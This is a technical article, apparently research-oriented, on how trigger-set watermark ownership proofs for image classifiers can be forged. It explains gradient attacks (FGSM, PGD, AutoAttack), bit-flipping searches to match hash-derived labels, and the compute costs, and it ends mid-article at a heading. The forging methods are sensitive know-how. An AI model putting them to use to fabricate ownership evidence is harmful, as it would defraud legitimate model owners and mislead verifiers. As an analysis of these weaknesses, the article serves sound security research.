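# Forging Model Watermark Evidence with Adversarial Perturbations

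## What is a trigger-set ownership proof, and why take its labels from a hash?

Model watermarking marks a trained machine-learning model so that its owner can later recognize a copy. In one common variety, the owner trains the model to give odd labels to a small, secret set of inputs, and later proves ownership by showing that a suspect model gives the same odd labels. A dishonest claimant may be able to forge this evidence for someone else's model without changing the model. The claimant tailors a set of inputs to that model using adversarial perturbations, which are small, calculated changes to an image that alter a model's output. Some schemes try to prevent this by using a cryptographic hash function to set the odd labels.

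Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs common in this literature, has ten labels, including frog, ship and automobile. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it labels most of the training photographs correctly. The data and computing time cost money, so the trained model can be worth stealing.

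*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical dispute. A thief obtains the model, for example by compromising a server or through an insider, and opens a rival service with it. Inspecting the weights would help the owner a good deal, but the thief is unlikely to hand them over without a lawsuit. The owner can still send inputs and read outputs as any customer would, so the ownership test has to rely on those outputs. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a service returns only a class, or a set of class probabilities, for each input.

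### One proof from start to finish

The method goes back to *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), which used a known attack, the backdoor, to prove ownership of a model. A backdoor is behavior trained into a model so that certain inputs produce wrong outputs chosen in advance. Neural networks have more adjustable weights than their task needs, which leaves room to memorize a few exceptions. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images, assigned each a random class (one became an "automobile"), and included two of these images in every batch of training data. The marked CIFAR-10 model reproduced all 100 labels, while an unmarked model matched 7. On ordinary test photographs the two were about equally accurate, at 93.8 and 93.4 percent.

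The images and their assigned labels form the trigger set. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, published the same year by Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), describes a similar method that uses ordinary pictures with a secret overlay as well as pictures from an unrelated domain. IBM obtained a similar patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (2021), by Gu, Huang and colleagues. Both designs are now more of historical interest than in current use. Lee and colleagues defeated the marks of eleven trigger-set schemes, including these two.

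The recipe is still used, and *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for a worked example. One of its tasks is MNIST, which involves sorting handwritten digits into ten classes. The owner starts with a secret key, a random value that seeds everything else. A program uses the key to generate 50 geometric patterns that look nothing like digits, and it draws a label from 0 to 9 for each pattern, with all ten equally likely. The owner adds copies of these 50 pairs to the training data until they make up about 1 percent of it, which for MNIST means nine copies of each, then trains the classifier on the mixture and releases it.

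When a suspicious service later appears, the owner becomes a claimant who must convince a verifier, the party who judges the claim. Either of them sends the 50 patterns to the service and counts how many of the returned labels match those from the key. In the experiments, models that had learned their triggers returned between 47.7 and 50 matching labels on average. One simple classifier, which builds each class by adding up its training examples in a single pass, did not learn the triggers with that amount of trigger training and scored close to chance. An honest owner's claim can therefore fail if the model did not learn the triggers.

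### How many matches are enough?

Even if the claimant's key is unrelated to the suspect model, some labels will match by chance. When the key's labels are drawn uniformly at random from *c* classes, each image matches with probability 1/*c*, which is one in ten for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Adi and colleagues got this figure by assuming that an unmarked model labels meaningless images at random, which real models don't necessarily do. Poursiami and colleagues point out that the assumption is unnecessary because the key's labels are themselves random. If a model classifies every geometric pattern as an 8, the key's label for a given pattern is still 8 only one time in ten.

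The number of lucky matches *M* among *s* images then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of getting *m* or more is

$$P(M \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{s} \binom{s}{j}\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^{s-j}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *j* matches, which is the number of ways to choose the *j* matching images times the probability that those images match and the others do not. With 50 images and ten classes, an average of 5 images match by chance. The probability of 11 or more matches is 0.935 percent, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.029 percent. A verifier who tolerates one false claim in a hundred can set the decision threshold, the smallest match count that counts as proof, at 11. A verifier who wants fewer than one in a thousand needs a threshold of 14. Poursiami and colleagues tested the formula on unrelated keys and models, with 36,000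 trials per dataset. On MNIST, 0.925 percent of the trials had at least 11 matches.

Probabilities this small are awkward to compare, so Kallas and Furon (2022), in *ROSE*, convert them into bits and call the result rarity:

$$R = -\log_2 P(M \ge m).$$

Each additional bit in the score halves the chance that a random key would do as well as the claimant's. With ten classes, 11 matches out of 50 score 6.7 bits, 14 score just under 12, and all 50 score 166. Kallas and Furon use 20 bits, a chance of about one in a million, as an example threshold. With 40 images, reaching it takes 16 matches. Their watermarked CIFAR-10 model had 37, which scores 110 bits.

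*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the labels from the owner's digital signature and, instead of using the 1/*c* rule, estimates the threshold from the suspect model's actual distribution of outputs. This seems a sensible precaution wherever claimants have some say over the labels, since anyone who knew that a model classifies all noise as "bird" would assign "bird" to every trigger.

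The threshold also has to guard against two kinds of attacker. A thief has someone else's model and wants the owner's true claim to fail, typically by pruning or retraining the model until the match count drops. A forger wants a false claim to succeed on a model they neither trained nor marked. Raising the threshold hinders the forger but helps the thief. Liu and colleagues list three thresholds a judge could use: the highest score among independently trained models, which is lenient to claimants; the lowest score among known stolen copies, which is strict; or an average over both groups, which they consider the most sensible in practice.

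Most of the literature has focused on model theft. Lee and colleagues argue that claiming someone's model without first hiding the owner's watermark is pointless, because the owner's trigger set still works and the claimant would need further proof to win. This is reasonable when the target model has a watermark and its owner defends it. It does not cover the case that Liu and colleagues study, where the accused trained the model independently and may have no trigger set to counter a forged one.

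### Writing down the outputs

*Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the crudest forgery, which needs no mathematics. The forger collects some images, sends them to the finished model, records the labels it returns, and presents the images and labels as a trigger set. With 50 images, the forger scores 50 out of 50. The formula would assign this result 166 bits of rarity, although it took only 50 queries, because the formula assumes the labels were drawn independently of the model, and the forger copied them from it.

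*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its mark is mainly in the internal states of a spiking neural network, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, so reading it normally requires access to those states. On an unmarked model, an honest random key matched 13 of 32 internal bits, while a key chosen after inspecting the model matched all 32. The mark placed in the model's outputs was no safer, since a claimant who picked output pairs to suit the model raised the score there from 16 to 32.

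A match therefore shows that a model and a trigger set agree, but not which came first. To address this, Adi and colleagues required owners to publish a timestamped commitment, a cryptographic record of the trigger set that does not reveal it, before any verification. This works only if the owner registers in time. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery with Purification-Agnostic Curriculum Proxy Learning*, wanted a protocol without registration, in which the evidence would be sufficient on its own. They and several others turned to hash functions.

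### Taking the labels from a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into what looks like a random number. SHA-256, which Zhu and colleagues use, always produces 256 bits. Three of its properties matter here:

- The same input always gives the same output, so a verifier can recompute any hash.
- Changing a single bit of the input scrambles the whole output, with no pattern that would let anyone steer the result.
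- Computing the hash is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backward and find an input that gives a chosen output.

The label is the remainder when the hash, read as a whole number, is divided by the number of classes. For example, if a photograph of a ship hashes to 73,914,826 (real values have about 77 digits) and there are 10 classes, the remainder is 6. If class 6 is "frog", the photograph's label is "frog". Brightening one pixel by the smallest possible step makes no visible difference, but it might change the hash to 20,558,163, which leaves a remainder of 3 and makes the label "cat". Such a change leaves the label the same one time in ten. Other schemes cut a long hash into pieces and turn each piece into a label, which is easier with a hash function whose output length is adjustable. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), a scheme for marks in a model's weights, uses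 one called SHAKE-256.

The rule adds almost no work for an honest owner. The labels would have been random anyway, so the owner hashes each image, takes its label from the hash and trains the model to output that label. Bao and colleagues add that the label should seldom be the correct one for the picture, because correctly labelling a ship is no evidence of who made the model. With ten classes, the hash gives the true label about one time in ten, and Adi and colleagues had already required the verifier to check that every trigger label is wrong.

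A forger needs the model's output for an image to equal the label that the hash assigns to it. The owner achieved this match by changing the model. The forger cannot do that, and any change to the image can also change its label. The forger can no longer just record the model's outputs as labels either, since the model may output "frog" for an image that the hash labels "cat".

Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this in which each trigger image is a hash of the one before, so one starting image and a key generate the whole set. They used 38 images for ten classes and set the threshold at 36 matches. The owner's set matched all 38 times. A forger who picked a starting image and followed the rules got 3.4 matches on average, about what you would expect by chance. The result is sound but limited, because this forger was only guessing.

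A forger can improve on simple guessing when a scheme mixes a secret key into the hash, as many do. Different claimants then get different labels for the same images, so a forger can query the model once and try many keys on an ordinary computer. Kallas and Furon note that if a random key passes with probability *p*, a forger needs to try about 1/*p* keys. At 11 matches of 50, that is 107 keys, which takes almost no time. A threshold that is adequate for a key fixed in advance can therefore be worthless against a claimant who chose the key afterward, and verifiers who rely on the hash alone need far more bits.

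The forger can also keep only the images whose hash-derived label already matches the model's output. If each label depends on only one image (some schemes tie all the labels together to prevent this), about one abstract picture in ten will match by chance, so 500 pictures should yield about 50 matches. Ordinary photographs yield fewer matches because the label must be wrong for the picture, and an accurate classifier is seldom wrong. If the model mislabels 6 percent of photographs, and the hash gives the same wrong label in a tenth of those cases, the forger keeps about 6 photographs per thousand.

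The supply of mistakes limits this forger. Kallas and Furon point to a much faster source of them: targeted adversarial examples, which are images altered until the model outputs the label the forger has chosen. They note that Adi and colleagues ran no experiment to support their claim that choosing images and labels at random makes such attacks "extremely hard".

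## How does a gradient attack push an input to a chosen label?

A targeted attack begins with the same calculation as training. To train a classifier, a program measures the error in the classifier's output with a number called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more images.

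Backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to the input just as easily. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so its input gradient is a list of 3,072 slopes. An attacker who wants the model to label a ship "frog" computes the loss as if "frog" were the right answer, then changes the color values to lower that loss. The weights stay fixed because the forger's claim is about a model that someone else has already trained.

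The gradient has a simple form. For an input *x*, the classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1. With $J(x,t)$ for the cross-entropy loss on the target label *t*, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x J(x,t) = \sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_t.$$

If the model gives nearly all the probability to "ship", the sum is almost exactly the gradient of the ship score. The loss gradient is then roughly the gradient of the gap between the ship and frog scores, so lowering the loss means narrowing that gap.

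### Why small changes are enough

Suppose the gap responds almost linearly to the inputs, with a mean absolute slope of 0.01. Color values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and the attacker may change each by up to eight steps, or 8/255. One such change moves the gap by about 0.0003, which is negligible. But the attacker knows the sign of every slope and can make all 3,072 changes push the same way:

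$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

That is enough to overturn a moderately confident decision. If the model had split its probability 70 to 30 between "ship" and "frog", the gap was 0.85, and the model now predicts "frog". Random noise of the same size would move the gap very little, because most of the pushes would cancel. If all the slopes are equally steep, noise typically moves the gap by about 0.017, 55 times less than the attack does.

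*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument in general form. If a linear score has *n* inputs and a mean absolute slope of *m*, changing each input by ε moves the score by ε*mn*. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε.

Whether real networks are that linear is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along the direction of this kind of attack than along a random one, which counts against the linear explanation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured the target's score along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, the score changed mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both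 findings may be right, since the score can rise steadily even if its slope changes slightly at many points.

In practice the changes can be even smaller than in the example. Carlini and Wagner's attack made a classifier assign CIFAR-10 images to a randomly chosen wrong class, and the largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 0.013, or about three of the 255 steps.

### Two ways to measure the budget

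The perturbation budget ε caps the difference between the altered image and the original. Under the L-infinity norm, every color value may change by up to ε. Under the L2 norm, ε caps the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. They are not equivalent, because changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value, but the attacker may instead concentrate the change on a few pixels that matter most.

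### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole L-infinity budget at once. Their version is untargeted: it adds ε times the sign of the gradient to raise the loss on the true label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the targeted rule, which swaps in the target label and reverses the direction:

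$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so a steep slope and a shallow one produce equally large changes. That is the best use of an L-infinity budget, since a smaller change to a less important pixel would save nothing. An L2 budget rewards larger changes where the slope is steeper. The L2 version therefore keeps the proportions of the gradient and scales it to length ε:

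$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x,t)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x,t)\rVert_2}.$$

In both cases the attacker then clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and continues from there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a classifier's resistance. In targeted form, with step size α, the L-infinity rule is

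$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)},t)\big)\Big),$$

and the L2 rule is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x^{(k)},t)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x^{(k)},t)\rVert_2}\right).$$

Π is the projection, which returns an image to the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For L-infinity, the projection clips each color value to its allowed range. If a value that started at 100 on the 0–255 scale may range from 92 to 108, and a step takes it to 110, the projection sets it back to 108. For L2, the projection shrinks the whole change. If the change has length 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, the projection multiplies every difference from the original by 5/6. It also keeps all values between 0 and 1.

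For their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point inside the budget. They also ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at different images but at very similar losses, so an attacker would gain little from a great many restarts. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind.

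### Why one step often misses the target

A forger needs a targeted attack because the hash determines the label. The chosen class must score higher than all the others, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the right one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls the targeted problem strictly harder.

Carlini and Wagner's comparison is the most useful evidence here because it includes targets chosen at random from the wrong classes, much as a hash would choose them. They counted an attack as successful no matter how much it had to change the input.

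| Model's dataset | Classes | One signed step, random target | Many signed steps, random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 42% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 51% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2% | 99% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one signed step could push every image to some wrong class. It reached a randomly chosen target class only 2 percent of the time, and it never reached the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

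FGSM can miss the target label even with a larger budget, because it measures the slopes only once, at the original image, and then moves in a straight line. For about half of the CIFAR-10 images, none of the points Carlini and Wagner tried along that line had the target label. Another class may overtake the target along the way, or the slopes may change so that the original direction no longer helps. PGD measures the slopes again at every step, so it can change direction.

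FGSM can still be dangerous when there are few classes. Suppose the labels were fixed in advance and a forger hit 25 of 50 targets on a ten-class model, in line with the 51 percent above. That would score about 40 bits of rarity, twice the example threshold of 20. With 1,000 classes, the same forger would expect one match out of 50, which random keys achieve about 5 percent of the time. The better method, at twenty steps on each of 50 images, requires only 1,000 gradient calculations. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that no attack they tested took more than a few minutes per image.

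The attack treats color values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can undo a very fine adjustment. A forger can guard against this by making the target score lead every other score by some margin. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for the minimum margin. With PGD, the forger can get a similar effect by continuing for several steps after the label changes, then checking the rounded image.

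### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because many researchers were testing their defenses with badly tuned attacks. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is an untargeted PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and it resumes from the best image so far.
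- **Targeted APGD** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the gap between the true and target scores by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant makes no difference.
- **Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and a target class, approximating that boundary as flat at each step.
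- **Square** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that improve the result, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The change of loss in targeted APGD matters because cross-entropy on the true label can leave an untargeted attack with no gradient. If the model gives the true label a probability of almost 1, the two terms in the gradient formula above cancel. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7 percent, while targeted APGD cut it to 41.2 percent. Cross-entropy on a wrong target avoids the cancellation but can still fail numerically. Carlini and Wagner found this on networks with scores so large that the computer rounded the other probabilities to zero. Using the scores directly avoids the rounding.

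AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks makes the model give any wrong label. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly. For 48 of 49 defended models with deterministic outputs, Croce and Hein measured a lower robust accuracy than the published one, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

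The package needs changes before it can be used for forging. Its targeted attacks target only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so all of them are covered, but on ImageNet a random wrong label has less than a 1 percent chance of being among the nine. The targeted loss also only pushes the target's score above the true class's, so a third class may still score highest. A forger would have to supply the hash-derived label as the only target and accept an image only when the model returned that label.

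Targeted APGD is the most useful part after those changes, especially against a model that resists plain PGD. FAB is less suitable for forging because it stops at or very near the boundary, where a slight disturbance can reverse the result. Against an ordinary model, targeted PGD is simpler and seems sufficient. Bao and colleagues mention FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack as possible forging tools but used only PGD in their experiments, with the two budgets given above.

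### How much access the forger needs

FGSM, PGD, APGD and FAB all require the gradient, and computing it normally requires the full weights. Anyone can download these if the model's developer publishes them. A model behind a paid service is harder to attack, and how much harder depends on what the service returns.

If the model returns scores or probabilities, the forger can estimate the slopes by changing one color value at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 3,073 queries per step, so 20 steps on 50 images would need about three million. Random search needs fewer queries. Square, a random search attack, would use at most 250,000 on the same 50 images under AutoAttack's limit of 5,000 per image, though a version aimed at one chosen label might need more.

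If the service returns only the label, small changes to the input usually leave the output unchanged. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes HopSkipJump, an attack for this situation. It finds the boundary between two labels by binary search and estimates the gradient's direction from the labels of nearby inputs. To get a picture of a ship labeled "frog", the attacker can start with a picture that the model already labels "frog" and move it toward the ship picture while keeping that label.

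The forger can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting images on the real model, but this is less reliable. A seven-step PGD attack on one of Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 models reduced accuracy from 87.3 to 50.0 percent when it used the model's own gradients, but only to 64.2 percent when it used a separately trained copy.

### How much resistance do the best models offer?

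The main way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which the model is attacked throughout training and taught the correct labels for the altered images. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models, lists results on CIFAR-10 for attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An ordinary model classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, but 0.0 percent under attack. The hardened model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04 percent under attack. In April 2026 the leader, a 2024 model trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, scored 73.71 percent. The runner-up had scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10 percent.

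Most hardened models do much worse than the leaders. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 of them and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44 percent. Their mean accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.49 percent, 12 points below the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from weaker network designs, but the mean loss is still 7.6 points when they are compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Many owners will presumably not accept that loss of accuracy, so a forger will often face a model that hasn't been hardened. Hardening is also more difficult when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66 percent.

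These figures count any wrong label as a failure of the model, so they understate how hard it is to reach a chosen label. Against the CIFAR-10 leader, AutoAttack finds some wrong label for 26.3 percent of test photographs, including the 6.3 percent that the model already gets wrong, and the success rate for one given wrong label must be lower. But a forger can discard the photographs on which the attack fails, so this kind of robustness makes forgery more laborious without ruling it out. At a success rate of 26.3 percent, the forger would need 190 photographs to get 50 successes, and at a tenth of that rate, about 1,900.

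A forger can also exceed the benchmark's perturbation budget, because the verifier receives only the altered image and cannot measure how far it is from an original that the claimant never submits. The starting image doesn't have to be a photograph, since honest trigger sets often contain abstract pictures. Carlini and Wagner altered a completely black image to make an MNIST model classify it as each of the ten digits, without any of those digits becoming recognizable to a person. But a trigger label must be wrong for its picture, which limits how much the forger can change. With enough changes, a picture of a ship would become an actual picture of a frog, and the verifier would reject it.

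## If altering an image changes its hash, how can the two still be made to agree?

A gradient attack works because the model's scores change gradually with the pixels, so each step can move the output a little closer to the target label. A cryptographic hash has no gradient to follow, and altering the image changes its hash, which can also change the target label. Suppose a photograph of a ship hashes to "frog", and the forger takes a hundred steps to make the model output "frog". The altered photograph has a new hash, which gives "frog" only one time in ten.

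Bao and colleagues state that a forger can modify images until hash and prediction match, but they don't explain how. Kallas and Furon describe a forger who first settles the model's output, then makes tiny changes to the image that change the hash but not the output, and stops when the hash gives the class the model already outputs. They calculate how much effort this takes under increasingly strict label rules, which they call levels.

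### Labels that ignore the image

At Level 0, altering an image cannot change its label, because a random number generator seeded with the owner's secret key draws the labels independently of the images. The forger picks *s* images and a key, uses the generator to draw *s* labels, and runs a targeted attack on each image.

Kallas and Furon count the work in model passes, where one pass means running one image through the model to get its output. They price a gradient at two passes, since backpropagation has to go through the network forward and then backward. An attack of *t* steps on each of *s* images therefore costs

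$$W_0 = 2stF,$$

where *F* is the cost of one pass. They take 100 steps as typical. With 40 images, the forger needs the equivalent of 8,000 passes.

That is very little computing. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) timed 100 steps of five different attacks on ImageNet photographs and reported averages between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds per image, so 40 images would take about a minute. A stricter verifier doesn't help much. With ten classes, each additional matching image adds 3.3 bits of rarity and requires another 200 passes, so demanding twice as many bits would only double the forger's time to about two minutes.

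### Labels computed from the image

Level 1 is per-image hashing with the secret key mixed in. For *c* classes, the label of image *x* is

$$y = H(x;\,\text{key}) \bmod c.$$

One option is for the forger to run the whole attack, compute the hash of the result, and start again if the two labels differ. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/*c*, so an image takes *c* attempts on average, and the total rises to 2*tscF*. For 40 images and ten classes, that is 80,000 passes, or about ten minutes at the speeds above. With 1,000 classes, it would be 8 million passes, or between 12 and 17 hours.

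Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Kallas and Furon's forger attacks the image once, aiming at some class, say "frog". The forger then picks a color value at random and flips its lowest-order bit, which turns 118 into 119, or 119 into 118. The model almost certainly still outputs "frog". The hash, however, is completely new, and it gives "frog" with probability 1/*c*. If it gives something else, the forger flips another bit. This takes *c* hashes on average, so the cost is

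$$W_1 = s\,(2tF + cH),$$

where *H* is the cost of one hash. In the example, the forger needs 8,000 passes and about 400 hashes. Hashing a CIFAR-10 image takes an ordinary processor some microseconds, so the 400 hashes add a few milliseconds to a minute's work. Even with 1,000 classes, the forger needs only 40,000 hashes and no additional passes.

Some images take more tries than others, but with ten classes, only about one in a hundred will need more than 44. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, which allow 3,072 single flips and 4.7 million pairs of flips, so the forger will not run out of candidates.

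The search works because the hash is more sensitive to small changes than the model is. The hash's scrambling was supposed to keep the forger from steering the label, but it lets the forger draw a new one at random by flipping a single bit. The forger can also finish the images one at a time, because changing the second image doesn't undo a match on the first. Kallas and Furon's Level 2 prevents this by hashing all the images together.

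The search could be even easier if a careless verifier's rule hashed the whole image file, including its text fields, because the forger could then try different comments in the file without changing any more pixels.

### Rounding first, and leaving a margin

The verifier will hash the rounded values stored in the image file, so the forger has to round the attacked image first, check that the model still gives the intended label, and only then start flipping bits to find a matching hash. If the forger searched for a match before rounding, saving the file would change the data, and the new hash would redraw the label.

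Rounding is the more dangerous of the two disturbances. It moves each value by up to half a step, and Zhang and colleagues model these errors as evenly spread when the attack's changes are large compared with one step. Over 3,072 values, such errors have an L2 norm of 16 steps, or 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is an eighth of the usual L2 budget of 0.5 and 16 times the size of a single flip.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often rounding ruins an attack. Carlini and Wagner wrote that it would "slightly degrade" their adversarial images. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published attack tools with their default settings and found that rounding hurt 14 of them. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 100 to 10 percent, and that of DeepFool, another attack that looks for very small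 changes, from 100 to 23 percent.

The two accounts may be compatible. Carlini and Wagner counted only successes that survived rounding, and described a repair that adjusts one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. The default settings that Bu and colleagues tested apparently did not make up for the successes lost to rounding. Both of the badly affected attacks minimize the change to the image, so the altered image tends to end up right at the border between two classes. Zhang and colleagues observed that rounding can move such an image back into its true class.

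A forger can also avoid most of the problem by choosing a suitable attack. Bu and colleagues found no loss for the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD whose steps are whole pixel units. Targeted PGD under the L-infinity norm should behave the same way if it starts from the original photograph and takes steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, because every value it visits is then a whole number of pixel units.

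The L2 version of PGD takes fractional steps, so the forger has to round its results, and it helps to do this often. In Zhang and colleagues' own attack, rounding after every step let later steps correct the rounding errors. The average change to an ImageNet photograph was 0.32 in L2 length, compared with 1.43 when they rounded only at the end, and the attack always succeeded either way. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, which preserved more successful attacks than rounding to the nearest whole number.

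The flips need far less protection. Kallas and Furon call it "highly likely" that a flip leaves the model's prediction unchanged. They report no measurement, but arithmetic supports the claim. If the gap between two scores has a mean absolute slope of 0.01, as in the earlier ship-and-frog example, one flip moves the gap by about 0.00004. Even 44 average flips, all in the wrong direction, would move it by less than 0.002. A lead of 0.01 over the next-highest score would be ample, and a few more attack steps can provide much more.

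To be more careful, the forger can undo each flip before trying the next. The final image will then differ by only one bit from an image the model has already labeled as intended. Confirming the result takes one more pass per image, adding 40 passes to the 8,000.

### When does the forger need a gradient?

Under per-image hashing, the forger can flip bits to make the hash map to any class, so the model doesn't have to predict a particular wrong one. A targeted attack is necessary when the label is fixed in advance, as at Level 0, but here the forger can run an untargeted attack, see which wrong label the model outputs, and flip bits until the hash matches that label.

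This makes a large difference when there are many classes. Carlini and Wagner found that one signed step pushes ImageNet photographs into some wrong class far more easily than into a chosen one. Zhang and colleagues' untargeted results, which include rounding, suggest that the attack could need much less computation. Trying several budgets, they found that a single signed step changed the label of 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images that their model had classified correctly, but the changes were large, with an average L2 length of 5.65. Twenty steps of L2 PGD succeeded on all of the images with an average length of 0.66. With one budget that is large enough, 20 steps on 40 images take 1,600 passes instead of 8,000.

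A hardened model also protects less under this rule, because the forger can now use any wrong label. Attacks on the leading CIFAR-10 model succeed 26.3 percent of the time, so a forger would need about 152 photographs to produce 40 triggers.

Sometimes the forger needs no gradient. Kallas and Furon's Level 1 test checks only whether the model's output equals the hash-derived label. The forger could take an ordinary photograph that the model correctly labels "ship" and flip bits in it until its hash also gives "ship". Forty photographs would take 40 passes through the model and 400 hashes, and the set would score 133 bits of rarity. The method would work even against a paid service that returns only a label. This is an inference from the test's rule, since neither Kallas and Furon nor Bao and colleagues tried it, but the steps are simple and there is no obvious obstacle.

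Liu and colleagues also require trigger labels to be wrong for their images, and a verifier who checks this would reject the whole set. An honest owner can easily comply by flipping a bit before training if a photograph's hash happens to give the correct label.

The same check does little against abstract pictures, which have no correct label for the verifier to compare. The forger can send 50 of them to the model, record the outputs, and flip bits in each picture until its hash agrees with its output, instead of searching through hundreds for chance matches. To make the check effective, the verifier would have to require recognizable photographs.

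Even then, the model's ordinary mistakes might be enough. Kallas and Furon's CIFAR-10 models were about 83 percent accurate, so 235 photographs should contain 40 that such a model gets wrong. Bao and colleagues' model was 94 percent accurate, so the forger would need 667. The forger keeps the mislabeled photographs and flips bits in each until its hash gives the model's wrong answer. This yields ten times as many matches as waiting for mistakes that already match their hashes. The table compares the expected effort of getting 40 matches under per-image hashing with ten classes, leaving out the final check.

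| What the verifier accepts | What the forger does before flipping bits | Model passes | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any label that matches the hash | Records the model's output for 40 photographs | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong labels only | Collects the mistakes of an 83%-accurate model | 235 | 400 |
| Wrong labels only | Collects the mistakes of a 94%-accurate model | 667 | 400 |
| Wrong labels only | Runs 20 attack steps on each of 40 photographs | 1,600 | 400 |
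| Wrong labels only | Runs 100 attack steps on each of 40 photographs | 8,000 | 400 |

The rows without a gradient attack and the 20-step row are calculations. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a closely related trick, in which someone with access to two models can look for inputs on which the models disagree, then submit one model's answers as a watermark. This also takes no gradient.

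Counting matches overstates the strength of evidence built from natural mistakes. A classifier is more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a truck, whereas hash-derived labels should be spread evenly over the classes. A verifier could check for that pattern or test whether unrelated models make the same mistakes. With a gradient attack, the forger can choose photographs freely and draw the target classes at random, so the labels will be distributed like an honest owner's. That seems to be the main reason to run 8,000 passes when a few hundred might be enough.

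### Label rules that tolerate small changes

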